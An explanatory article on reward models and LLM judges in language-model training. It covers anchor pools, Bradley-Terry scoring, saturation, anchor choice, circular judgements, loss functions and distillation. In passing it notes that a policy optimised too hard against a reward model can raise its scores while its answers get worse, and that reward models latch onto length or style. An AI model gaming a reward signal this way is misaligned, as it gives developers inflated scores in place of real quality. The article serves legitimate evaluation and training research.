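# Replacing comparisons with a fixed pool of rated examples by a learned reward model

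## What is a reward model learned from ratings, and what does it replace?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need many such scores to choose between drafts of an answer, select training material, and steer the training of the language model itself. Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the result of a sum or run a piece of code. But no program can check whether an explanation is clear or whether a summary has left out the important part, so scores for such tasks have to be based on human judgement.

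A rating is a recorded judgement of quality. It can be a score, such as four out of five, or a choice between two answers, and it can come from a person or a model. Developers can use ratings in two ways. They can keep a small, fixed set of rated answers and have a powerful language model compare each new answer with them, or they can train a smaller reward model on the ratings and have it score new answers on its own. The reward model needs less compute for each score and can handle material the fixed set doesn't cover, but the judgements behind its scores are much harder to inspect.

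### Two ways to score an answer

Comparing answers with a fixed set requires a judge, which is a language model that developers prompt to score answers or choose between them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a typical prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Under this prompt, the judge must impartially compare two assistants' answers to a user's question, weighing qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth and ignoring the answers' order and length. It must then explain its reasoning briefly and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie.

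In the comparisons discussed here, one answer is new and the other comes from an example pool, which is a fixed, curated set of answers the developer already has ratings for. A new answer gets a high score if it beats most of the good examples and a low score if it loses even to the weak ones. Some developers go further and compare every answer with an anchor, which is either a single fixed answer or one model's answers.

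Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used anchors of this kind, with people as the judges. Their models summarised Reddit posts, each of which came with a summary by the original poster. The researchers measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the poster's. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model) won 61% of these comparisons after training on human feedback. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43%.

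A reward model scores an answer without comparing it to a second one. Developers start with a base model, a language model already pretrained on a large body of text and often further trained to follow instructions. They add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a question and answer into a single number, then train the whole model on ratings until it gives higher numbers to the answers raters preferred. Once trained, the reward model also needs no examples or written instructions. Its standard of comparison is stored in its weights, whereas a judge's is in a prompt that anyone can read.

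### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a reward model is to score a list of candidates and sort them by score. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to earlier work on search engines, where engineers fitted scoring functions to explicit ratings or to users' clicks.

The other uses involve a policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model whose answers are scored. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers to the same question from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy. Lambert notes that companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where users pay for extra computation on each query.

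A developer can also use the scores to filter training data. In rejection sampling, the policy generates many answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful cases, according to Lambert), the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the policy further on the best. The developer can select the best answers for each prompt or across all prompts. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers to each, keeping the top answer per prompt gives one training example for every prompt, while keeping the five highest scores overall gives two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth.

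Reinforcement learning needs the most scores. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, over thousands of batches or more. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score can raise scores while making the answers worse. Training this way takes far more scores than people could supply by hand, and a large judge that makes several comparisons for each score soon becomes expensive.

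### Where the ratings come from

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead of numerical scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people preferred.

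The labels can come from experts, hired crowds or judge models. Experts know what the developer wants but have little time. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, but they could not do enough comparisons themselves, so they recruited labellers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the results. On a sample of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the labellers matched the researchers' judgement about as well as the researchers matched one another's. Roughly a quarter of the labels would still have been different if another researcher had given them, and a reward model trained on the labels cannot identify which ones.

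Judge models are the newest source of labels. A developer can have a large judge label thousands of pairs and then train a smaller reward model to reproduce its choices. Researchers call this distillation. The smaller model is the student, and the teacher is the larger model or a group of human raters.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair records which answer won, and a reward model has to return a score. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B equals A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes:

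P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If answer A has a score of 2.0 and answer B has a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so A should win about 82 comparisons in 100. If answer C has a score of −1.0, B should beat C at the same rate, and A should beat C about 95% of the time, even if no rater ever compared A and C. A modest number of comparisons can therefore place many answers on one scale, which is much of the formula's appeal.

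Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other. Here too, only differences matter. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues chose theirs by shifting all the scores so that the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts averaged 0.

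The formula is an assumption about raters, and real raters can violate it. If a majority prefers A to B, another majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, no set of three scores can reproduce all of those results. Under the formula, the chance that the weaker answer wins also shrinks towards zero as the gap between the scores grows, but a tired person sometimes clicks the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. With that correction, the 82% above becomes 79%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap.

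### From video clips to written principles

Learning a reward from human judgements is older than modern chatbots. In TAMER, the first system in Lambert's history, people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned from a model of those scores. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, training agents to play Atari games or control simulated robots. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so paying a person to watch and score all of it would have cost too much.

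The researchers had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Three processes ran in parallel. The policy acted and received the reward that the reward model predicted. The system selected pairs of one- to two-second clips and sent them to a person, who chose the better clip, called it a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model updated its weights to fit all the choices so far. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. With about an hour of human feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious formula. Unlike people who score prose, they could check their results on most tasks against a true score, which was hidden from the agent.

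Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text. They repeated a cycle of collecting comparisons between summaries, training a reward model on them, and training the policy against the reward model. Sending labellers large batches of pairs and retraining on everything collected so far gave them more control over quality than updating the model continuously. They released 64,832 comparisons. OpenAI later used broadly the same method for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and then for ChatGPT. The method became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

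In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from a language model. They wrote 16 principles about harmful content. For each pair of answers to a provocative prompt, they drew one principle at random and asked the model which answer fitted it better. They recorded the model's probability for each answer, so the labels showed how strongly it preferred one over the other. They mixed the resulting 182,831 labelled pairs on harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a single reward model.

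Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained this way to assistants trained on earlier human labels for harmfulness. But the crowdworkers in this final test were told to favour answers that engage with a question over answers that dodge it. The people who supplied the older labels were not, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those labels rewarded dodging. Some of the preference may therefore come from the change in instructions rather than the switch from human to machine labels, which is easy to overlook once the labels have been used to train a model.

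Lambert reports that many developers now use prompted judges instead of reward models to create and use preference data, although judges tend to do worse on benchmarks built to test reward models. The choice between the two is still open and depends on what a developer has to score.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a team runs a service that answers questions such as "Why does bread rise?" in about 100 words. Three editors assembled a pool of 20 answers and argued over each one until they agreed on a score from 1 to 5. The pool covers school science and household technology, but not law, medicine or money. A large language model judges each new answer by comparing it with all 20 examples, so one score takes 20 comparisons.

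The team also has a budget for 20,000 labelled pairs. With the same number of judge comparisons against the pool, it could score 1,000 answers, and each further answer would need more comparisons. If it uses the labelled pairs to train a reward model, it can keep scoring new answers by running only the smaller model.

When the team replaces the pool with a reward model, it gives up a set of examples that an editor can easily check and correct. She can read the whole pool in ten minutes. If she notices that the best-rated examples are all long, she can swap in a good short one, and the judge will use it in the next comparison. The pool's weakness is that it is small, so the judge may have to compare an answer about a tenancy deposit with, for example, an explanation of yeast.

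Twenty thousand pairs can cover tenancy deposits and many other subjects, and the reward model will score any answer, even on a subject its training didn't prepare it for. But the editor can't tell from the weights whether it scores answers higher for being long. Rereading the labels won't help her much either, because, as Bai and colleagues point out, nobody can feasibly summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, even when developers publish them. If she suspects a bias towards length, she has to test for it, change the labels and train the model again.

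## How does judging by comparison with a fixed pool of examples work, and what limits it?

A judge compares a new answer with a pool of examples, which serve as anchors. The choice of anchors can affect the score as much as the choice of judge.

### From verdicts to a score

The judge's prompt contains a question, the new answer and an anchor. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a prompt, where Response A comes from the model in training and Response B is a fixed reference answer. The judge must decide which is better for the user, and the reference can lose, for example if the new answer is safer or follows the request more closely. But the prompt describes Response B as a high-quality reference, which could bias the judge towards it. A developer can avoid that risk by not telling the judge which answer is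 the reference.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt (position bias). The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, the comparison counts as a tie. Scoring one answer against 20 anchors then takes 40 judgements.

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is a win rate, which counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. An answer that beats 12 of 20 anchors, ties with 4 and loses to 4 gets (12 + 2) / 20 = 0.70. The alternative is to fit the Bradley-Terry model by finding the score r that best explains the results, given the anchors' own scores. If every answer is compared with the same anchors, the fit ranks the answers in the same order as the win rate. This is because the best r makes the expected number of wins equal the actual number,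 so more wins always mean a higher r. The fit is useful when answers are compared with different anchors, because it accounts for the anchors' strength. It gives no finite score to an answer that wins every comparison.

Some developers use the judge's probability for its verdict as the score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *RRC* because the probabilities often collapse and no longer work as scores when a judge reasons in writing before giving a verdict. The probability also reflects the judge's confidence, which may differ from how much better one answer is. They instead trained a policy on counts of wins, and it reached 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline model's, compared with 35.8% when they trained on probabilities.

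Rated examples can also appear in the judge's prompt as guidance, in which case the judge scores the new answer without deciding whether it beats them. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the reference answers to hard maths problems, and it became 16% more accurate at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The gain may not carry over to requests such as one for a clear explanation, which has no single correct answer to check against. Guidance also leaves no record of wins and losses, so a developer who suspects that one of six examples is lowering scores has to remove them one at a time and rerun the judge.

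### Comparing versus scoring

A judge could mark each answer out of ten without anchors, which takes only one call per answer, but judges tend to give the same few marks. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge with 7 billion parameters marked 600 samples of a model's reasoning against a written rubric and gave 573 of them the top score. Marks this uniform are little help in ranking the samples or identifying what a policy should improve.

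In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) tested both methods on two judges from Google's Gemini family, using 2,046 written descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land. Each judge scored descriptions from 0 to 10, ranked them in groups and compared them in pairs. Yu then measured how often each method put two attempts in the right order according to the simulator's own reward, counting a tie as half right.

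| Judge | Scoring each | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Ties explain much of the gap. The stronger judge, Flash, gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of its pairs had equal scores. When the two scores in a pair differed, Flash was right about 61% of the time and Flash-Lite about 63%. These figures are much closer to the comparison results, although the pairs with different scores were presumably easier to judge. Comparison seems to help mostly by making the judge choose between answers it would otherwise score equally.

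The gap matters more here than the absolute figures, because some of the apparent errors came from a simulator rule that the judges' instructions left out. The simulator gave no landing bonus to craft that stood still on the pad with their engines firing slightly. When one craft crashed and the other didn't, both judges ranked the pair correctly almost every time.

When two attempts were nearly equal, all three methods were close to chance. *ConRub-Med* (2026), an experiment in training a model to answer medical questions, found a similar limit with written answers. The share of answer groups with identical scores rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, when 85% of the ties were at full marks. A judge that compared answers in both orders produced a usable preference in only 90 of 847 tied groups.

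### Why a distant anchor adds little

Comparison has its own version of the full-marks problem. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the new answer has score r, and that the pool contains K anchors with scores a_1 to a_K. The expected win rate is the average chance of beating each anchor:

S(r) = (1/K) × Σ sigmoid(r − a_k)

If we write p_k for sigmoid(r − a_k), the chance of beating anchor k, then the slope of the win rate is:

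S′(r) = (1/K) × Σ p_k (1 − p_k)

The slope is how much the win rate rises when the answer gets slightly better. Each of its terms is largest, at 0.25, when the answer and the anchor are equally good, and shrinks towards zero as the gap between them grows in either direction.

With a single anchor at 0, improving an answer from 0 to 0.5 raises the win rate from 50% to 62%, but the same improvement from 3 to 3.5 raises it only from 95.3% to 97.1%. This flattening is called saturation. Over 100 prompts, the second gain amounts to about two more wins, which the ordinary noise in the verdicts can easily hide.

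A Bradley-Terry fit can't undo saturation. It can stretch the scale so that 95.3% and 97.1% are half a point apart again, but this stretches the errors by the same factor. p(1 − p) also measures how much information one verdict gives about r, so a developer needs between five and six times as many comparisons at a distance of 3 as at a distance of 0 to estimate r with the same precision.

Spreading the anchors out makes the win rate more sensitive to differences in quality at the extremes and less sensitive in the middle. With anchors at −2, 0 and 2, the step from 3 to 3.5 adds 3.6 points to the win rate instead of 1.8, but the step from 0 to 0.5 adds 7.6 instead of 12.2. A developer who knows roughly how good the answers will be should put most of the anchors at that level.

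### Which anchors work best

Many benchmark designers instead use the strongest available model as the anchor, or a weak one as a baseline. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, of which 500 are difficult user queries on subjects such as software and mathematics and 250 ask for creative writing. They took answers from 22 models and had five judges compare every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. Each verdict had five levels, from a clear loss to a clear win.

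For each judge, they used all the comparisons to fit a full ranking of the models. They then tried to recover that ranking from only the comparisons with a single anchor, using each of the 22 models in turn as the anchor. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows results for five of the anchors, with DeepSeek-v3 as the judge. A prompt counts as informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor.

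| Anchor | Agreement with the full ranking | Agreement with people | Informative samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor for recovering the full ranking, with a tau of 0.957, and o3 was the worst, with 0.818. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so Gemma 3 27B put 5 pairs in the wrong order and o3 put 21. Plotting tau against each anchor's own rank gives an inverted U, with good anchors in the middle and poor ones at both ends.

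The evidence is strongest for anchors at the top of the ranking. OpenAI's o3, which DeepSeek-v3 ranked first, was the worst anchor with all five judges, and its agreement fell to 0.662 with GPT-OSS 120B as judge. Results for anchors at the bottom are less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor anchor with DeepSeek-v3 as judge but better than average with both GPT-OSS judges, which ranked the models differently. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 older models, the weak Falcon 40B was the worst anchor (0.600) and Mixtral 8x22B tied for the best (0.964).

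Saturation explains the pattern, since DeepSeek-v3 preferred o3's answer to every other model's on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Two-thirds of the comparisons with o3 therefore gave almost no information about how the other models ranked. If verdicts were only wins and losses, even an ideal anchor could separate two models only when one beat it and the other lost to it, which can happen for at most about half of all pairs. The five-level verdicts raised the highest share to 61% because they also separate slight wins from clear ones.

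Uninformative prompts reduce a benchmark's effective size. If one of two models does better on 55% of the informative prompts, Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a developer needs 617 informative prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That means about 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard has only 750. It has enough to detect a 60% advantage, which takes 251 prompts with o3 Mini and 341 with o3. For an anchor of average informativeness, a test that also uses the size of each win reduces the total needed to detect a 55% advantage from 1,143 prompts to 930.

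Agreement with people was much lower. DeepSeek-v3's full ranking scored 0.495 against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. An anchor can therefore recover nearly all of a judge's ranking and still produce one that is far from human opinion. Using Qwen3 32B as the anchor gave better agreement with people than the full ranking did, but some of that is probably luck, since there were 22 anchors to pick from. Changing only DeepSeek-v3's anchor moved agreement with people by 0.26, more than the 0.18 variation across the five judges' full rankings.

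A developer can spot poor anchors with a small test. When the researchers estimated informativeness from ten prompts and at least eight models, their estimates correlated above 0.91 with the full results. They also advise against using an outside anchor for three or fewer models, because comparing every pair takes no more comparisons.

Scoring single answers is harder than ranking models, because a ranking averages results over hundreds of prompts, while a pool of 20 gives each answer only 20 comparisons. The anchors in these tests also answer the same question as the new answer. Most examples in the invented bread-and-deposits pool don't, so a pool like that may do worse than the figures suggest.

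### Judgements that go in circles

The saturation formula assumes that every answer has a place on one scale. A single judge can violate this assumption by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, as the majorities did in the earlier example. Its judgements are then non-transitive, and A's score depends on whether the pool contains B or C. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval's prompts, using four sets of three models. They found cycles on 4.0% to 8.5% of the prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on 20.9% to 22.9% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance on this measure. Both judges are several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

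GPT-4-Turbo gave circular preferences most often when the three models were closely matched. This is awkward for a developer, because anchors close to the new answer protect best against saturation. I still expect close anchors to be the better choice, since circular preferences affected fewer than one prompt in ten even in the worst case.

Averaging removes most of the problem when the aim is to rank models. Xu and colleagues found no circles in the overall win rates of 20 models, provided they averaged both answer orders. The rankings still depended on the baseline. When they compared every model with every other and fitted the Bradley-Terry model, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. A developer who scores a single answer against 20 anchors can't rely on this averaging, and each verdict that flips from a win to a loss moves the score by 5 points.

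Comparing every model with every other soon requires too many comparisons. To reduce the number, Xu and colleagues also propose a scheme based on Swiss chess tournaments, which matches a new model with opponents near its current estimated level. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes 5 match-ups instead of 19.

Wang and colleagues correct circular preferences directly. They ask the judge about each pair several times and take a majority vote. If the majority preferences form a circle, they accept those with the largest margins first and reverse any that conflict with them. For example, if the judge prefers A to B by 5 votes to 0, B to C by 4 to 1, and C to A by 3 to 2, they reverse the last preference and rank the answers A, B, C. Majority voting can't correct a bias that appears in every vote, such as a consistent preference for longer answers.

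### Pools that age

As models improve, more of their answers beat an anchor that was once mid-range, and the win rate saturates. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore conclude that developers have to keep adjusting the anchor to the models they are comparing. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where the policy can improve within a single training run. Wang and colleagues take a small set of anchors from a reference policy, so the anchors stay fixed while the policy being trained may move away from them.

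Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that agreement with the full ranking rose as they added randomly chosen anchors. However, the gain was smaller than the difference between starting with the strongest model and starting with an average one.

Aggarwal and colleagues tried an anchor that changes with the policy. For each prompt, they drew one of the policy's current answers at random as a pivot and compared the others with it in both orders. With eight answers per prompt, this takes 14 judgements, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. They trained a small model using individual scores, the pivot or all pairs, and tested it on Arena-Hard's harder prompts and on creative writing. On the harder prompts, its win rate was 6.4% before training, 5.3% after training on individual scores, 6.3% with the pivot and 8.5% with all pairs. On creative writing, it rose from 6.9% to 12.4% with individual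 scores, 13.9% with the pivot and 14.7% with all pairs. The pivot did somewhat better than individual scoring on both sets, but on the harder prompts it was no better than leaving the model untrained.

A pivot stays close in quality to the answers it is used to rank, but its scores apply only within one batch. A developer needs some fixed anchors to tell whether this month's answers are better than last month's. One compromise is to add stronger anchors as answers improve, have the judge compare them with the old ones, and fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results. This puts old and new scores on the same scale, as long as the judge is reasonably consistent.

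### Tracing a score back to its examples

A pool makes it easy to investigate a suspicious score. Suppose a short, accurate answer about tenancy deposits gets a low score in the invented question-answering service. The editor can list the examples the answer lost to, read them and swap one out in a minute. Each of the 20 examples accounts for a twentieth of the win rate, so the swap can change any answer's score by at most 5 points. To keep older scores comparable, the team only needs to compare each stored answer with the new example.

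A trained reward model offers no such list, and most preference datasets leave out the raters' reasons, as Yu, Zeng and colleagues note in *RewardAnything* (2025).

The pool's record is also incomplete, because it shows which examples the answer lost to but not why. The reason for each verdict depends on the judge, whose weights are as hard to interpret as any reward model's. The judge can write an explanation, but it may not give the real cause. If the editor suspects that length decided a comparison, she can shorten the winning example without changing its content and run the comparison again.

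## How are ratings turned into a smaller reward model?

A developer collects prompts and answers, has raters or a judge rate them, forms pairs and filters out the bad ones. The developer then chooses a base model, replaces its output layer, trains the model and keeps one of the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). How much of the information in a rating the model retains depends largely on the loss, the formula that measures how far the model's scores are from the ratings.

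### From prompts to pairs

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 prompts from a public preference dataset and had four chat models from different families answer them, so that the answers varied in style and quality. For each prompt, they picked two answers at random and asked a teacher model to score both from 1 to 10. The answer with the higher score is labelled as preferred, and the difference between the scores shows how strong the preference is.

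When raters give scores, a developer can pair any two differently scored answers to the same prompt, so four rated answers yield up to six pairs. The pairs aren't independent, because if a rater scored one answer too harshly, the error affects three of the six. When a judge compares a pair in both orders and its verdicts conflict, the developer can drop the pair or record a tie.

It is hard to decide which pairs to filter out, because close pairs are both useful and unreliable. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports training a policy directly on filtered pairs. Two ways of choosing which pairs to drop worked almost equally well when they removed 20% or 40% of the data. When only the 10% with the widest gaps remained, performance collapsed. That run also had far less data, so the missing close pairs may not be the only cause. But in *Secrets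 of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the researchers judged that most labels were wrong in the 10% of their data with the weakest estimated preferences, and they flipped those labels before training.

### A new output layer

A reward model's single-number output layer, called a scalar head, replaces the layer that gives a language model its probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its formula is:

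r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h is the list of numbers that represents the text at its last token, when the model has read all of it. The head multiplies each number in h by a weight in w, then sums the results and a constant b. *CRISP* (2026), which covers reward models for cultural propriety, gives this formula for two students with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The head's weights start out random, so its first scores are meaningless. If the training data consists only of pairs, b has no effect, because only differences between scores matter.

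The student can also be large, as in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where the reward model started from a model with 72 billion parameters. Base models respond differently to training, and *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tried ten learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for every base model before comparing the models. The base model's own values can also affect the scores.

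### What each loss keeps

The standard loss for a preference pair follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, the loss is:

L = −log sigmoid(d)

If the gap d is 0.5, the model gives the preferred answer a 0.62 chance of winning, and the loss is 0.47. The slope of the loss is sigmoid(d) − 1, or −0.38, so training widens the gap. The slope shrinks to −0.10 at a gap of 2.2 and to −0.007 at a gap of 5, but never reaches zero. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that a hard label sets the target probability at 1, which the model can reach only with an infinite gap. The target is the same whether the preferred answer was far better or only slightly better.

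A soft label replaces the 1 with a probability q. It can be the share of raters who preferred the answer or an estimate from a judge, and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives both options. The loss becomes cross-entropy:

L = −q log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − sigmoid(d))

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap d is sigmoid(d) − q, which is zero when the model's probability equals the label q. With a gap of 0.5 and a label of 0.9, the slope is −0.28, and training widens the gap until it reaches 2.2. With the same gap and a label of 0.55, the slope is +0.07, and training narrows the gap to 0.2, because the model already scored the right answer higher but by too much.

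Hard labels can carry the same information as soft labels if the developer keeps every rater's vote. Nine votes for A and one for B give exactly the same total loss as ten copies of a soft label of 0.9 for A. A majority vote discards the dissenting vote, and with it whatever a minority of raters valued. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports a test of this on image classifiers. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, was 0.019 both with soft labels and with hard labels in proportion to the annotators' votes, but 0.082 with majority votes. When each image had only a few annotators, the hard labels fitted the full range of opinion better than soft ones. It is not yet known whether this holds for prose.

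Collecting several votes per pair also leaves less money for new pairs. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a judge trained on 5,000 prompts with ten annotations each did worse than one trained on a larger set of yes-or-no labels. The team in the invented question-answering service would probably do better labelling 20,000 pairs once than 2,000 pairs ten times.

Regression trains the model to reproduce each rating. The loss is (r − s)², where r is the model's output and s is the rater's score, so each answer can be used on its own. Regression also preserves the absolute level of the ratings. Two answers rated 9 and 8 stay above two rated 3 and 2, whereas comparing the answers within each pair would record only a gap of one in both cases. The method depends on raters using the scale the same way. If a strict editor gives a 3 where a lenient editor gives a 4, the model learns an average that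 matches neither rating.

A margin term adds the strength of a preference to a loss for pairs. One version is −log sigmoid(d − m), where d is the difference between the smaller model's two scores and m is the difference between the teacher's. If m is 2, a gap of 2 gives the same loss as a gap of 0 (a coin toss) under the standard formula. This widens the gaps for strong preferences faster but doesn't stop them growing. The other version, (d − m)², is lowest when d equals m, so it stops widening the gap at that point.

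Zhou and colleagues tested all five losses on a student with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the student's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning in which the better answer is known. Guessing would score about 50%. The second column shows the gap between the student's scores that each loss would push toward for a pair the teacher scored 8 and 5.

| Loss | Final gap | Accuracy, GPT-4o as teacher | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B as teacher |
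|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | No limit | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Hard labels with a margin | No limit | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Soft labels | 3 | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Regression on scores | 3 | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| Regression on the margin | 3 | 72.7% | 75.7% |

The soft labels here are sigmoid(m), so they lead to the same gap as the two regressions. The losses differ in how strongly they correct an error. If the student's gap is 3 and the teacher's margin is 6, the slope of the cross-entropy loss has a magnitude of only about 0.04, compared with 6 for the squared margin loss. Cross-entropy therefore teaches the student little about the size of large differences. Both regressions beat hard labels with both teachers, but which regression did better depended on the teacher, so the results don't show which one to use.

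### When to stop training

Many developers train reward models for a single epoch (one pass through the data). *RLBFF* (2025) cites earlier findings that Bradley-Terry models overfit after the first epoch, and *Nemotron-Cascade* tried longer schedules but got the best results from one epoch. Hard labels are part of the reason, because on a second pass the model can still lower its loss on pairs it already ranks correctly by widening the gap between their scores. It can also start to memorise individual labels, including wrong ones.

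The rule has exceptions. *CRISP*'s students trained for two epochs, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists several projects that got strong results with two or more. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes changing the loss instead, by adding a penalty that gets stronger as the predicted probability approaches 1.

Some teams keep the last checkpoint. Others save one every 50 steps or so and choose the one that scores best on pairs kept out of training. Those pairs are then no longer a clean test of the finished model, because the developer used them to choose it.

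### Getting more than a label from the teacher

A label records which answer is better but not why. Two answers from different models usually differ in length, layout and tone as well as accuracy, and the student can learn to rely on any of these differences. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the teacher make a second set of pairs.

The teacher first wrote its own answer to the prompt. It then compared the rejected answer with its own, explained what was wrong with the rejected one, and edited the rejected one as little as possible to make it equally good. In one example, the rejected answer gives L[0] as the last element of a Python list. The edited answer changes this to L[-1] and is otherwise identical.

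When the researchers asked the teacher to score such pairs from scratch, it often gave equal or nearly equal scores. They got larger differences by showing it the rejected answer's earlier score and the teacher's own critique, then asking it to score the edited version. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, this raised the student's accuracy from 75.8% to 78.7%. The teacher may exaggerate an improvement it has just explained, but the differences were still useful for training.

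The last component preserves the base model's language ability. The student keeps its original output layer alongside the scalar head and is still trained to predict the teacher's answers token by token. If the two models share a vocabulary and the teacher's probabilities are available, the student is also trained to match those probabilities.

With GPT-4o as the teacher, the student's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 70.3% with hard labels to 72.7% with margin regression, 76.8% with the edited pairs and 79.5% with the language component. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the full method reached 80.2%. This is close to the 83.9% that Qwen3-14B itself scored as a judge, although the student is less than a quarter of its size. Before training, the student scored 57.3% as a judge.

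Some of these gains probably have simpler explanations. The researchers added the edited pairs to the original ones, so the student trained on up to twice as many pairs. They also chose the weight of the language component by its results on the same benchmark. The component added 2.7 points at the best weight, but at the next weight up, accuracy fell to 76.0%, lower than without it.

A second benchmark, RM-Bench, shows how much the student relied on style. The student trained on GPT-4o's hard labels chose correctly in only 13.6% of the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This is far below chance. Adding the edited pairs raised accuracy on hard pairs from 19.0% to 34.6% and lowered it on easy pairs, where style points to the right answer, from 90.9% to 79.8%. This is consistent with the student relying less on style, although it still chose the more elaborate answer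 in most hard pairs.

The method helps most when prompts are scarce. With 1,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the teacher, the student scored 50.3% with hard labels and 76.1% with the full method. But the full method takes four teacher calls per prompt instead of one, because the teacher scores the first pair, writes an answer, edits the rejected answer and scores the edit.

Zhou and colleagues' reward model led the hard-label model by nine points on RewardBench, but its advantage was much smaller when people judged a customer service assistant trained with it. Five experts scored the assistant's answers to 1,000 test questions from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 before this training, 3.4 with the hard-label model and 3.5 with Zhou and colleagues' model.

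### Students that write out their reasoning

The students described so far read an answer once and output a number. Others, called generative reward models, are in effect small judges with extra training. They first write out their reasoning and then give a score or a verdict as text.

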